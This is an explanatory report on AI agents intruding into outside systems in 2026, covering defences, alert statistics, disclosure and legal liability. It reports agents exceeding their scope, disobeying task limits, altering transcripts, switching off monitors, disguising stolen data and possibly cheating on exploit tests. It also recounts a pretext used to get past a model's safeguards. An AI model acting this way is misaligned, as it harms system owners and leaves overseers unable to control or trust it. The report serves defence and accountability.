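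A signature identifies the service, which may have millions of users. In November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which runs an iris-scan identity system, proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation to connect agents to the people they act for. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* relays Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant with four clients. A bank that notices one client guessing passwords through Ezra can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The framework combines several levels of user identification with reputation, and the companies are still forming a working group. Both companies sell products in this area, and a system that linked every request to a person would also make people easier to track.

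Operators also have a reason not to sign, because a website can block an agent it recognises. Perplexity, for example, chose not to identify its shopping assistant to Amazon. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, Cloudflare lets agents choose whether to identify themselves, though websites may require it. A criminal will not sign honestly, and an agent working through someone else's service will appear under that service's identity. Signatures should therefore help most with accidental intrusions by operators that are willing to be found. With signatures, the victims of several laboratory tests in 2026 would have learned whom to contact much sooner, if they had noticed the visits.

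### Where protected logs fall short

Even a perfectly protected log can contain false entries. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey says that logs of his own design work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. In OpenAI's tests, agents altered parts of some transcripts. If an agent can edit a transcript before the harness copies it to permanent storage, the storage will preserve the altered version. The harness should write each entry from outside the sandbox, before the agent's next step.

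Hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. The monitors that OpenAI's agents switched off in October would have produced no records to protect while they were off. Having each machine log a short entry every minute, even when nothing happens, partly remedies this by making gaps in the log noticeable.

Storing logs costs less than many organisations fear. A website with 10 million requests a day, at 500 bytes each, produces 5 gigabytes of logs a day and 900 gigabytes in 180 days, which fits on one ordinary disk. Agent transcripts can be far larger. Searching the records and paying people to read them usually costs more than storing them.

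Logs contain personal data, such as network addresses, search queries and whatever users type into an agent. Under data protection law, organisations are generally expected to delete such data when they no longer need it, but write-once storage prevents deletion. One solution is to encrypt each person's entries under a separate key, then destroy the key to make them unreadable. The hash chain can still be verified if it covers the encrypted text, as it does in Schneier and Kelsey's design. With their design, an operator could also give a victim the keys to only the relevant types of entry, without revealing the rest.

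Transcripts may also contain credentials. In NordLayer's case, a write-once store of the coding assistant's transcripts would have kept the production passwords for as long as the lock lasted. Destroying the encryption key would not protect passwords that somebody had already read, so the organisation would also have to change them.

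## Preventing, detecting and containing intrusion by agents

Banning AI tools from an organisation's own computers does not stop an outside agent from reading its files. Eurasia Review makes this point about the Indian cases, in which the victims' own AI policies had no bearing on what happened. An outside agent can reach whatever the organisation has left exposed, so the defences are mostly the ones that work against human intruders. Agents have shortened the time an organisation can go without these defences, and a school or small manufacturer that uses no AI needs them as much as a technology company does.

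### Closing the ways in

A working key published by mistake is the easiest way into a system. Free scanning tools search code for text that matches the key formats of known services. They need to search old versions too, because a repository's history still contains keys deleted from the current files. An exposed key becomes useless only when it is cancelled at the service that issued it. According to NDTV, India's cybersecurity agency told organisations to replace exposed credentials, including those in code history, and listed payment keys stored as plain text among the weaknesses it had seen.

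Searching the logs after an intrusion can miss stolen credentials that need replacing. According to noze, a simple search at Hugging Face found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had disguised the data. Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to decode it.

Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from leaks that nobody notices. A program proves its identity to an issuing service and receives a token that expires after, say, an hour, when it must request another. A copy found in a public archive months later is therefore useless. Agents can use fresh leaks very quickly, though. According to OpenAI's chronology, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board on 11 July, 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed them. An intruder who controls the machine can also request new tokens just as the program would. Each token should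 therefore also open only one store or permit only one kind of action. A token that could only manage web domains would have saved PocketOS's database.

Test servers need the same login requirements and updates as live ones, and they should not hold live data or share live credentials. People often set them up in a hurry and then forget them, so the owner has to find them before securing them. GreyNoise reports that the PaperCut attacker built its target list partly with a commercial service that scans the internet. Owners can look up their own addresses in such a service to see roughly what an attacker would see.

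Software that opens strangers' files should run where a successful attacker would gain very little. The safest arrangement is a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that starts clean, holds no credentials and can only return its result. Hugging Face's file processor checked the outside addresses that an uploaded file could refer to, but noze explains that it did not check locations on the worker's own disk, so a file could point there instead. The workers could also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives programs on a machine that machine's own credentials. Hugging Face blocked this access across the cluster only after the intrusion.

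Least privilege limits what a stolen account can do, and segmentation stops one part of a network from freely reaching the others. The agents' biggest gain at Hugging Face came from an account that several clusters shared and that had mistakenly been set up with full administrator rights. Once the agents were in the private network, they could reach 181 devices with a key meant for automated software builds. A build machine does not need to connect to most of them.

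The PaperCut attacker also relied on excess privilege. GreyNoise found three routes from a print server to control of the victim's whole network. Some victims ran PaperCut under an administrator's account or on the domain controller, the server that manages accounts in a Windows network, and there the attacker made itself an administrator. Others had never fixed a pair of flaws from 2021. At the rest, the attacker found powerful credentials in the print server's memory. Moving a print server off the domain controller takes little effort or money.

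Outbound controls matter to the victim as well as to the agent's operator, because an intruder has to get instructions in and data out. The agents at Hugging Face did this through text-sharing sites, public datasets and more than a hundred throwaway addresses on a legitimate web service, without setting up a server of their own. A filter that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would have let all of this traffic through. Allowing only a short list of approved addresses would have stopped most of it, but not the traffic through Hugging Face's own platform, which the workers had to reach. SANS Internet Storm Center warns that blocking web traffic does not close every way out. It cites a channel in ChatGPT's code sandbox that the security company Check Point found and OpenAI closed in February 2026.

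Faster patching would have helped most of the PaperCut victims. The mass attack began on 1 September, five days after the supplier's advisory. An organisation that installs updates on one fixed day each month had about a 1 in 6 chance of patching within those five days. With weekly updates, the chance was about 5 in 7. A filter in front of the server can give an organisation more time to patch, as Cloudflare's did for one target.

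The measures can be matched to the weaknesses at Hugging Face. The last column shows why a defender needs several of them.

| Weakness at Hugging Face | Measure | What the agents could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Users' working tokens in a public dataset | Scan for exposed tokens and cancel them | Tried to open accounts of their own |
| File processor that could read its own disk | Disposable worker with no credentials | Read the worker's program code |
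| Workers able to get the machine's credentials | Block the metadata service | Used the worker's own account |
| Shared account with full administrator rights | Least privilege, with a regular check of who holds full rights | Used whatever narrower rights remained |
| Signing key among secrets that agents could read | Separate signing service | Requested signatures until they lost access |
| Private network key within the agents' reach | Approval of each new machine; segmentation | Reached other systems from the worker itself |
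| Workers free to contact outside services | Short list of approved addresses | Passed data through Hugging Face's own platform |
| Warnings spread over several tools | Combined alerts that reach someone at weekends | Carried on until that person acted |

OpenAI concluded from the incident that controls should overlap and be independent. Two firewalls are effectively one control if the same administrator account can switch off both. OpenAI also warns that protections decay, because production systems change constantly and a harmless-looking change can reopen an old gap. Continuous testing of defences is one of the nine areas in CERT-In's (2026) blueprint for resisting AI-assisted attacks. Eurasia Review suggests an exercise that even a small organisation could run, in which authorised staff deliberately misuse a service credential, then measure which records the credential reaches and whether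 anyone notices.

### What to do first with little money

Small organisations cannot do all of this at once. India's agency warned in April that small firms were particularly vulnerable because of their limited resources, according to Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns*. CERT-In's *Advisories* page now links to a set of 15 basic controls for them, which is still a lot for an organisation with one part-time technician. Judging by how many of the 2026 intrusions each step would have hindered for the work involved, a reasonable order is:

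1. Take everything off the internet that does not need to be there, including test servers, unused interfaces and administration pages.
2. Turn on automatic updates for whatever remains, starting with systems that outsiders can reach.
3. Require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for administrators and remote logins.
4. Search code, shared documents and settings files for keys, and cancel any that have been exposed.
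5. Remove administrator rights from programs and from the accounts people use every day.
6. Plant a few decoy credentials that alert someone's phone.
7. Pay an outside firm to watch the alerts at night.

Removing a system from the internet comes before updating it because removal also protects against unknown flaws. A company that writes software should probably move the fourth step to the top, since agents got into the Indian organisations through exposed keys. A second proof of identity protects people's passwords, but it does little for the tokens that programs use, because no person is present to provide it. An offline copy of important data should accompany the first step because, although it doesn't keep intruders out, earlier intrusions through PaperCut led to extortion, according to GreyNoise.

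Small organisations can also pay a supplier to run software for them. PaperCut sells a cloud version, and the attacker exploited the products that customers install and update themselves. With a hosted service, the customer depends on the supplier's security, but the supplier can patch the service in an afternoon, while hundreds of schools will take weeks to patch their own servers.

### Ten thousand false alarms

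Some intruders will get in anyway, and the owner then has to notice them among ordinary visitors. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when hostile requests are rare. Suppose a website receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and a detector flags 99 per cent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The staff then receive about 10,000 false alerts a day along with 99 true ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real.

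| Hostile requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hours to check them at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 842 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 842 |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.0001% | 5 | 10 | 1.25 |

Catching every hostile request adds one true alert and saves no work, while cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes the job possible for two or three people. The detector in the last row may be the most useful of the four even though it misses 95 per cent of hostile requests, because an intruder who sends 100 requests has to trip it only once to be caught. If each request has an independent 5 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. In practice the requests are rarely independent, and a rule that cannot recognise the misuse of a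 valid key will miss all 100. Ganesh Iyer of the security company Trellix told Business Standard that buyers should ask for concrete evidence that a product can identify such misuse.

Combining weak signals also helps. If a second detector has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes, both flag only about 10 of the same harmless requests a day and still flag 98 of the same hostile ones. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the intrusion, but the system did not rate them as serious enough, and nobody pieced them together until later. The security company Elastic has since matched its existing detection rules to each stage of the intrusion. This shows that the behaviour was recognisable, but a buyer also needs to know how many false alerts the same rules would raise on an ordinary day.

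Monitoring produces fewer false alarms when a program has a narrow job. An employee may have many reasons to open an unusual file, but a program that converts datasets has almost no reason to read stored passwords or contact the metadata service. Rapid7 recommends watching such programs for this behaviour. Least privilege also helps with detection, because each refused request is a warning sign.

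### Decoys that nobody should touch

A decoy credential is a key or password that looks real but gives no access and has no legitimate user. Any attempt to use it raises an alert. Decoy files and accounts work the same way. In ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy*, a specialist advises placing one or two files with hidden alert links among important documents, since anyone who opens them is probably snooping deliberately.

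Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because ordinary traffic almost never touches them. False alerts still occur, for example when a backup program tries every file or a curious employee opens a decoy. If that happens once a month and a real intruder trips a decoy once a year, one alert in 13 is real, and a single person can check them all. The request detector would produce about 3.65 million false alerts in the same year.

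Agents would probably try to use decoy credentials. On 10 July, OpenAI's agents checked whether the accounts behind the Hugging Face tokens they had found could upload files, then shared the tokens. A decoy among those tokens would have raised an alarm a day before the break-in. Some agents may learn to avoid keys that could be decoys, but they will then avoid real ones too.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been running trials to collect evidence on decoys. It plans to deploy at least two million decoy credentials or similar items, along with thousands of decoy systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Ninety per cent of organisations would rather not advertise that they use decoys, although there is some evidence that attackers who know about them become less confident. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and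 ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, results so far are positive, but decoys could create a false sense of security.

That warning is sensible, because a decoy doesn't stop anyone, and an intruder who goes straight to the customer database may never come across one. A decoy's location also affects what an alert means. Someone who tries a decoy key from a public code repository may be a criminal, a student or a laboratory's agent on a research task, whereas an intruder who tries one stored on an internal server is already inside the network.

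### Seven minutes to lose a network

The PaperCut attacker took control of an American high school's network seven minutes after first getting in. A person responding to an alert has to wake up or put down other work, log in, understand the alert and decide whether to disconnect a server. Hugging Face announced after its intrusion that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI now gives its teams 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false before it expects them to pause the activity, which is quick for people but would have been too slow to protect the school.

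GreyNoise's timeline shows eight takeovers in the first hour of the main campaign, so a team that needed an hour to respond would have been too late to stop any of them. But the attacker left many other victims alone for days after getting in, so a team that responded the next morning could still have removed it from those networks. Fast response matters most for the few systems and accounts that give direct access to everything else, such as domain controllers and the accounts that administer them.

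Automatic containment acts before anybody has read the alert. It can revoke an account's sessions and keys, and it can isolate a machine by cutting its connections to everything except the investigators' tools. The machine stays running so that evidence in its memory survives. Revocation is not always immediate, because systems that check only a token's signature will accept a revoked token until it expires. This is another reason to make tokens short-lived. If the intruder has stolen the key used to sign tokens, the owner has to replace that too.

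A false alarm now has a cost even if nobody looks at it. Let C be the cost of isolating a system for no reason, L the loss that isolation prevents when the intrusion is real, and p the chance that the alert is real. Isolating the system automatically makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose that a real takeover would cost £100,000. Disconnecting a print server by mistake costs perhaps £500 in lost time, so the server is worth disconnecting if the alert has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. Disconnecting an online shop by mistake might cost £50,000, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent. An alert from the decoys has a 1 in 13 chance of being real, or about 8 per cent, so it should disconnect the print server automatically but only call somebody to look at the shop.

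If the request detector's 99 true alerts all come from one intruder, only the first prevents a loss. The useful share of alerts is then nearer 1 in 10,000, far below the threshold, even though almost 1 per cent of alerts are real, which seems enough to pass the first test. An automatic lockout connected to this detector would block some 10,000 harmless requests a day.

An intruder could also trigger the alarms deliberately to lock out staff. The owner should therefore keep an emergency account that automatic rules cannot disable, with its password stored offline and an alert for every use. For disruptive actions, a compromise is to give a person a few minutes to object before the system acts. OpenAI is building a similar system that ends evaluations when alerted staff do not respond. The intrusion into Hugging Face's clusters took place over a weekend, and Sunil Sharma of the security company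 Sophos advises organisations to test their response for a 2 a.m. incident.

### AI on the defenders' side

The best-documented use of AI in defence in 2026 is also Hugging Face's. According to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes, its models sorted security signals, reconstructed the order of events and helped to decipher most of the material the intruder had encrypted.

Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, but it did not have people repeat the work by hand to check. The estimate is plausible, because nobody could read 17,000 disguised commands quickly. The evidence for faster detection is weaker. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, so the AI sorting did not raise an effective alarm during the first night, when the damage was still small.

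Hugging Face's responders first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The company wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that the team had started with an unnamed model from a leading American company. According to noze, Hugging Face's later report identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

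The filters are justified, because the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 told it that the work was defensive testing for a security firm, and a model that accepts such claims will help attackers. Verifying a customer's identity works better than judging their prompts. The Record reports that after the incident OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a "trusted access program", which lets it use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters. Approval during an emergency comes too late, though, and small organisations are the least likely to have arranged it beforehand. SANS and Hugging Face both advise testing a model on real attack material before an incident, and having one ready that runs on the organisation's own equipment. Organisations without the hardware or staff can ask their security supplier which model it uses and whether that model has been tested this way.

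Defenders can also use agents to attack their own systems before intruders do. OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly, and aims to test them continuously. It has published no results, so the project is not yet evidence that the method works.

### Do agents favour attackers or defenders?

The argument that agents favour attackers starts from the fact that a defender has to close every path, while an attacker needs only one. Agents make it easy to try many paths, and the criminals whom India's agency studied ran several agents in parallel for hours or days, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. Attackers can also learn from software updates, as the PaperCut campaign showed. Unlike defenders, they don't have to test whether their changes will break systems in use, and they don't have to follow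 a usage policy if they run their own model.

Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can read their own source code and settings, search for flaws without hiding, and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. One repair can protect thousands of organisations, as when JFrog fixed, for everyone who uses Artifactory, the eight vulnerabilities that OpenAI was credited with finding. An agent that tries many paths also fails many times, as in the two weeks of attempts that Perplexity withstood, and each failure gives defenders a chance to notice it.

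Average success rates on exploitation tests are a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. In July SANS cited tests in which the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 per cent of exploitation tasks as a reason not to overstate the danger. But by OpenAI's count, models eventually produced correct answers to 78 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks, though some may have cheated.

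Both sides can now find flaws quickly, so the outcome depends largely on how fast each can use what it finds. An attacker can use a new flaw the same day, while a defender has to get the repair onto every affected machine. PaperCut had published its advisory before the attack began, so finding the flaws sooner would not have saved the victims unless they had also installed the update sooner. Agents therefore give attackers the advantage over organisations that change their systems slowly, including most schools, small firms and public bodies. Hugging Face, as quoted by noze, concluded that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." But a company that updates automatically, gives its programs few permissions and can test its own systems with the same models may gain an advantage over attackers.

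This judgement is based on a small and biased sample. Security companies publish most of the cases and benefit from alarm, while successful defences are seldom reported. For example, no count includes organisations that patched PaperCut on 28 August.

### Will blocking agents harm legitimate ones?

Many agents visit websites for good reasons, such as comparing prices, collecting public statistics or reading pages to people who can't see them. An owner who blocks every agent to stop a few hostile ones also turns away customers and researchers. If agents made a tenth of the 10 million daily requests, including all 100 hostile ones, a perfect block on agents would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests for each hostile one. A real block would also miss some agents, because an agent working through its user's browser looks much like the user, and criminals will disguise agents as people.

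Blocking agents can also lead them to more harmful behaviour. Agents blocked by the Australian health institute's main site went on to its pre-production server, and at Hugging Face agents used real people's accounts after some had run into anti-bot checks. These cases don't prove that the checks caused the later behaviour, but they show that agents may keep trying after being blocked.

The objection is strong against attempts to separate agents from people, but weak against the other measures described here. Cancelling a leaked key, isolating a file processor or limiting what an account can read works the same way whoever makes the request. Eurasia Review similarly recommends restricting the resource and recording access whether or not the caller is human. A shopping assistant can work as before when the shop protects its customer database better.

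Owners may still need to limit agents because of the load they create, such as the 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's site. Limiting the number of requests from each visitor slows such traffic without banning anyone, but a group of agents using different addresses can stay under the limit. Owners of public data can also offer a complete file to download, which puts less load on their servers than answering thousands of separate requests. Since agents probed statistics sites only after ordinary requests had failed, an error message with a link to the data might prevent some of the probing. Nobody has published a test of that idea, but it would be easy to try.

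## What the organisations that run agents owe to those affected

An owner whose defences fail may never notice the intrusion, and what happens next depends on whoever ran the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October 2026 that they would welcome laws requiring them to report their agents' intrusions, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to do so, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

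An operator could owe a system owner six duties: to keep the agent within its scope, stop it if it exceeds that scope, preserve the evidence, notify the owner, repair the harm, and let outsiders check the operator's account of events. The law covers some of these duties, but mostly after someone has suffered a loss.

| Duty | Legal obligation | Voluntary practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent within its scope | Reasonable care, where the owner can sue for negligence | Isolated tests with limited outbound connections |
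| Stop the agent | Carrying on after a warning can make the operator liable | Staff on call; automatic shutdown in development |
| Preserve evidence | Applies once a lawsuit or official investigation is likely | OpenAI kept copies before its July clean-up |
| Notify the owner | Usually none, unless personal data or a regulated service is involved | OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations |
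| Repair the harm | Only if the owner proves a claim | Technical help and briefings |
| Accept outside investigation | Subpoenas, warrants and regulators' powers | METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI |

A public promise can have some legal force, because US consumer protection law treats a company's broken commitments to its customers as deception. This does little to help the owner of a foreign statistics site, who is not a customer.

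### The Medicare portal

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in UTC, the date many reports give), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, operates the portal.

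After the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It retrieved public and non-public data, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

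OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to an inbox for security reports from the public, and the agency did not notice it until a daily check the next afternoon.

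| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | 29 days |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 1.5 days |
| From reading it to taking the portal offline | 4 days |
| From then to informing the Prime Minister's office | 4 days |
| From then to the public announcement | 5 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days, although it apparently did not know about the intrusion for most of that time. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because Services Australia tested the reported flaw itself and confirmed it two working days after reading the email. Much of OpenAI's checking therefore duplicated work that the owner was better placed to do. Until then, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

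The agency was also cautious about publicity. On 18 September its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An operator and an owner can both prefer silence, so telling the owner does not guarantee that the public finds out. The Georgia vote dashboard is another example. *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia's Election Data* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet Townhall that quotes Axios, reports that Anthropic had notified the state two or three weeks before Georgia disclosed the incident on 25 October, following a reporter's inquiry. An unnamed source told Axios that the White House had pressed the state to disclose it sooner.

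Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion on 24 September, Australian time. The government set up a task force to review how it handles AI-related incidents and to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Albanese said the government would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

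Officials and OpenAI gave different counts of the affected sites. Albanese mentioned three others, at the health institute and at agencies in New South Wales and Victoria. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the agents' activity there "entirely normal" because they had reached only public information (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

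OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that month that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had learned that it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

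On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching security obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The legislation is due in 2027. The recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a site that tracks such incidents.

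OpenAI is not expected to face charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The police therefore had not decided whether the access was lawful. The government owned the portal and could have reported the access to them.

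### What a useful notice contains

The Medicare email was one of many such notices. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, including four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. It was still searching some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, so the number of notices will probably rise. That number depends on how much data OpenAI has reviewed as well as how badly its agents behaved, so a developer that searched none of its data would send no notices even if its agents had behaved badly.

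In September a ministerial adviser in Canberra, citing press reports, said OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, nearly two weeks before the Medicare email. But if the company decides when an incident is ready, it also decides when to start counting the days. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports OpenAI's view that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

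A notice should help the owner answer the questions that follow any intrusion:

| What the notice should state | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|
| First and last contact, with the time zone | Find the entries in its own logs before they expire |
| Network addresses and accounts the agent used | Search for other visits and block them |
| The weakness, in enough detail to fix it | Close it to everyone |
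| Files read, changed or created, and any copies kept | Warn the right people and remove what the agent left |
| Credentials the agent saw | Replace them |
| Which records the operator searched, and which are missing | Judge how much "no evidence" is worth |
| A named person to call | Check that the notice is genuine |

The email to Services Australia did several of these things. It explained the weakness in general terms, described what the agent had read and written, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Apart from being late, its main fault was that it went to the wrong recipient. An operator should send a notice to the owner's security contact and telephone somebody senior. If the owner is a public body, the operator should also inform the national cybersecurity agency.

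Early notices will sometimes be wrong. If OpenAI wrote to every site its agents had visited in an odd way, some recipients would spend days investigating intrusions that never happened. A short first message, labelled as provisional and followed by a fuller one, reduces this wasted work. It could ask the owner only to save the site's logs, which takes minutes but must be done before the logs expire.

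### What developers have changed

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack is mainly to isolate risky tests more strictly, limit the outside addresses they can contact, keep staff available round the clock to escalate serious alerts, and build a mechanism to shut down a run if nobody responds. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitored models in training in real time and had assigned a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improving alignment. Outsiders can't check that figure, and the company decides which work counts as alignment.

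There is some evidence that detection has improved. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but an agent still got into somebody else's system after OpenAI had begun making changes. The company's coding agents also switched off internal monitors that month.

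Anthropic says it has introduced measures to block the kind of action its model took in Georgia. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case like OpenAI's on Australian government sites. This finding is reassuring only if the review would have recognised such a case, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police.

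Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks the remedy can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. For security exercises he is surely right. A research agent needs web pages, but a developer could often give it saved copies during training and testing. The agent would then get less practice with live sites, which is a real drawback for the developer. At present, the owners of those sites bear the burden when agents practise on them.

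### Who is liable when an agent disobeys?

Walsh wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), expects that to be very difficult. The relevant Australian offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires intention and knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company or its staff had both.

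Australia's Criminal Code might make a company liable for what its AI agents do, because a court can attribute fault to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. A prosecutor might argue that a company that rewarded models for workarounds had such a culture. But the Code attributes the acts of officers, employees and agents to a company, and "agent" ordinarily means a person or firm acting on the company's behalf. It is unclear whether software could qualify.

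The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which avoids the problem of intent. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The UK and Australia already have similar offences for bribery, where a company can be guilty of failing to prevent an associate's bribery unless it had adequate procedures to stop it. But in a bribery case a human being has paid or offered a bribe, while a law on AI models would have to define the harmful conduct itself. The Medicare agent did little damage, so a definition based on damage might not cover it. The wording also targets developers, so it might miss a company that carelessly runs another firm's model. Edison notes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not yet defined how much knowledge or negligence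 the offence would require.

An owner suing for negligence must show that the operator owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and thereby caused a loss, but need not prove intent. Failing to check whether a supposedly sealed test has internet access looks careless. Loss is harder to prove, because courts in common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm between strangers, and an owner whose files are intact has mainly paid its own staff to investigate. The operator can also argue that the owner was partly at fault. The Medicare portal was an old system with a flaw that any visitor could have exploited, which might reduce the damages but would not excuse the intrusion.

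Small losses also discourage lawsuits. Suppose each of 100 notified organisations spends 40 hours checking its systems, at $60 an hour. Each loses $2,400, less than the $5,000 loss a US company needs to sue under the main computer-misuse statute. Together they lose $240,000, about half of what OpenAI says it spends on its review each day. No single owner has much reason to sue, and even if they all did, the total would hardly deter OpenAI.

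Contract law helps the owner of an affected system only if the owner has a contract with the agent's operator. An operator may have accepted a website's terms by opening an account, but the Medicare agent did not use an account. Contracts between a developer and its business customers can settle which of them ultimately pays, but cannot remove the claim of an owner who never signed them.

Operators may also argue that the agent disobeyed. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face broke instructions to use only a named flaw. English courts rejected a similar defence for human employees in 1862. They held a London bus company liable for a driver who had blocked a rival's bus against its written orders, because he was doing the company's work at the time. The rule does not extend directly to AI agents, but its reasoning fits them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a simpler system when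 it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice. The sum was about C$800, and the decision does not bind other courts.

Instructions to an agent should count as one precaution among several. An operator can fairly claim to have taken care if it wrote a clear scope, enforced it with outbound controls and monitored the run, but not if it relied on the instruction alone after other agents had ignored theirs.

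Enforcement over these intrusions has been slow. On 4 August a group of US state attorneys general accused OpenAI of letting a model reach several computer networks "without reasonable controls or oversight" and promised "decisive action" (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). The language resembles that of a negligence claim, but the letter is an accusation based on press reports. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Texas has since sued OpenAI, but over ChatGPT's safety and its use by minors.

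### Reporting rules and their gaps

The EU and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
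| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | The state |

A voluntary code of practice sets the EU's deadlines for reporting incidents, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused, but the underlying duty to report applies to all four.

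The Medicare intrusion would probably have fallen outside all three laws, because nobody died or was injured and no essential service stopped. California's law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor might argue that the Hugging Face attack met this test, but the defence would have plenty of counterarguments.

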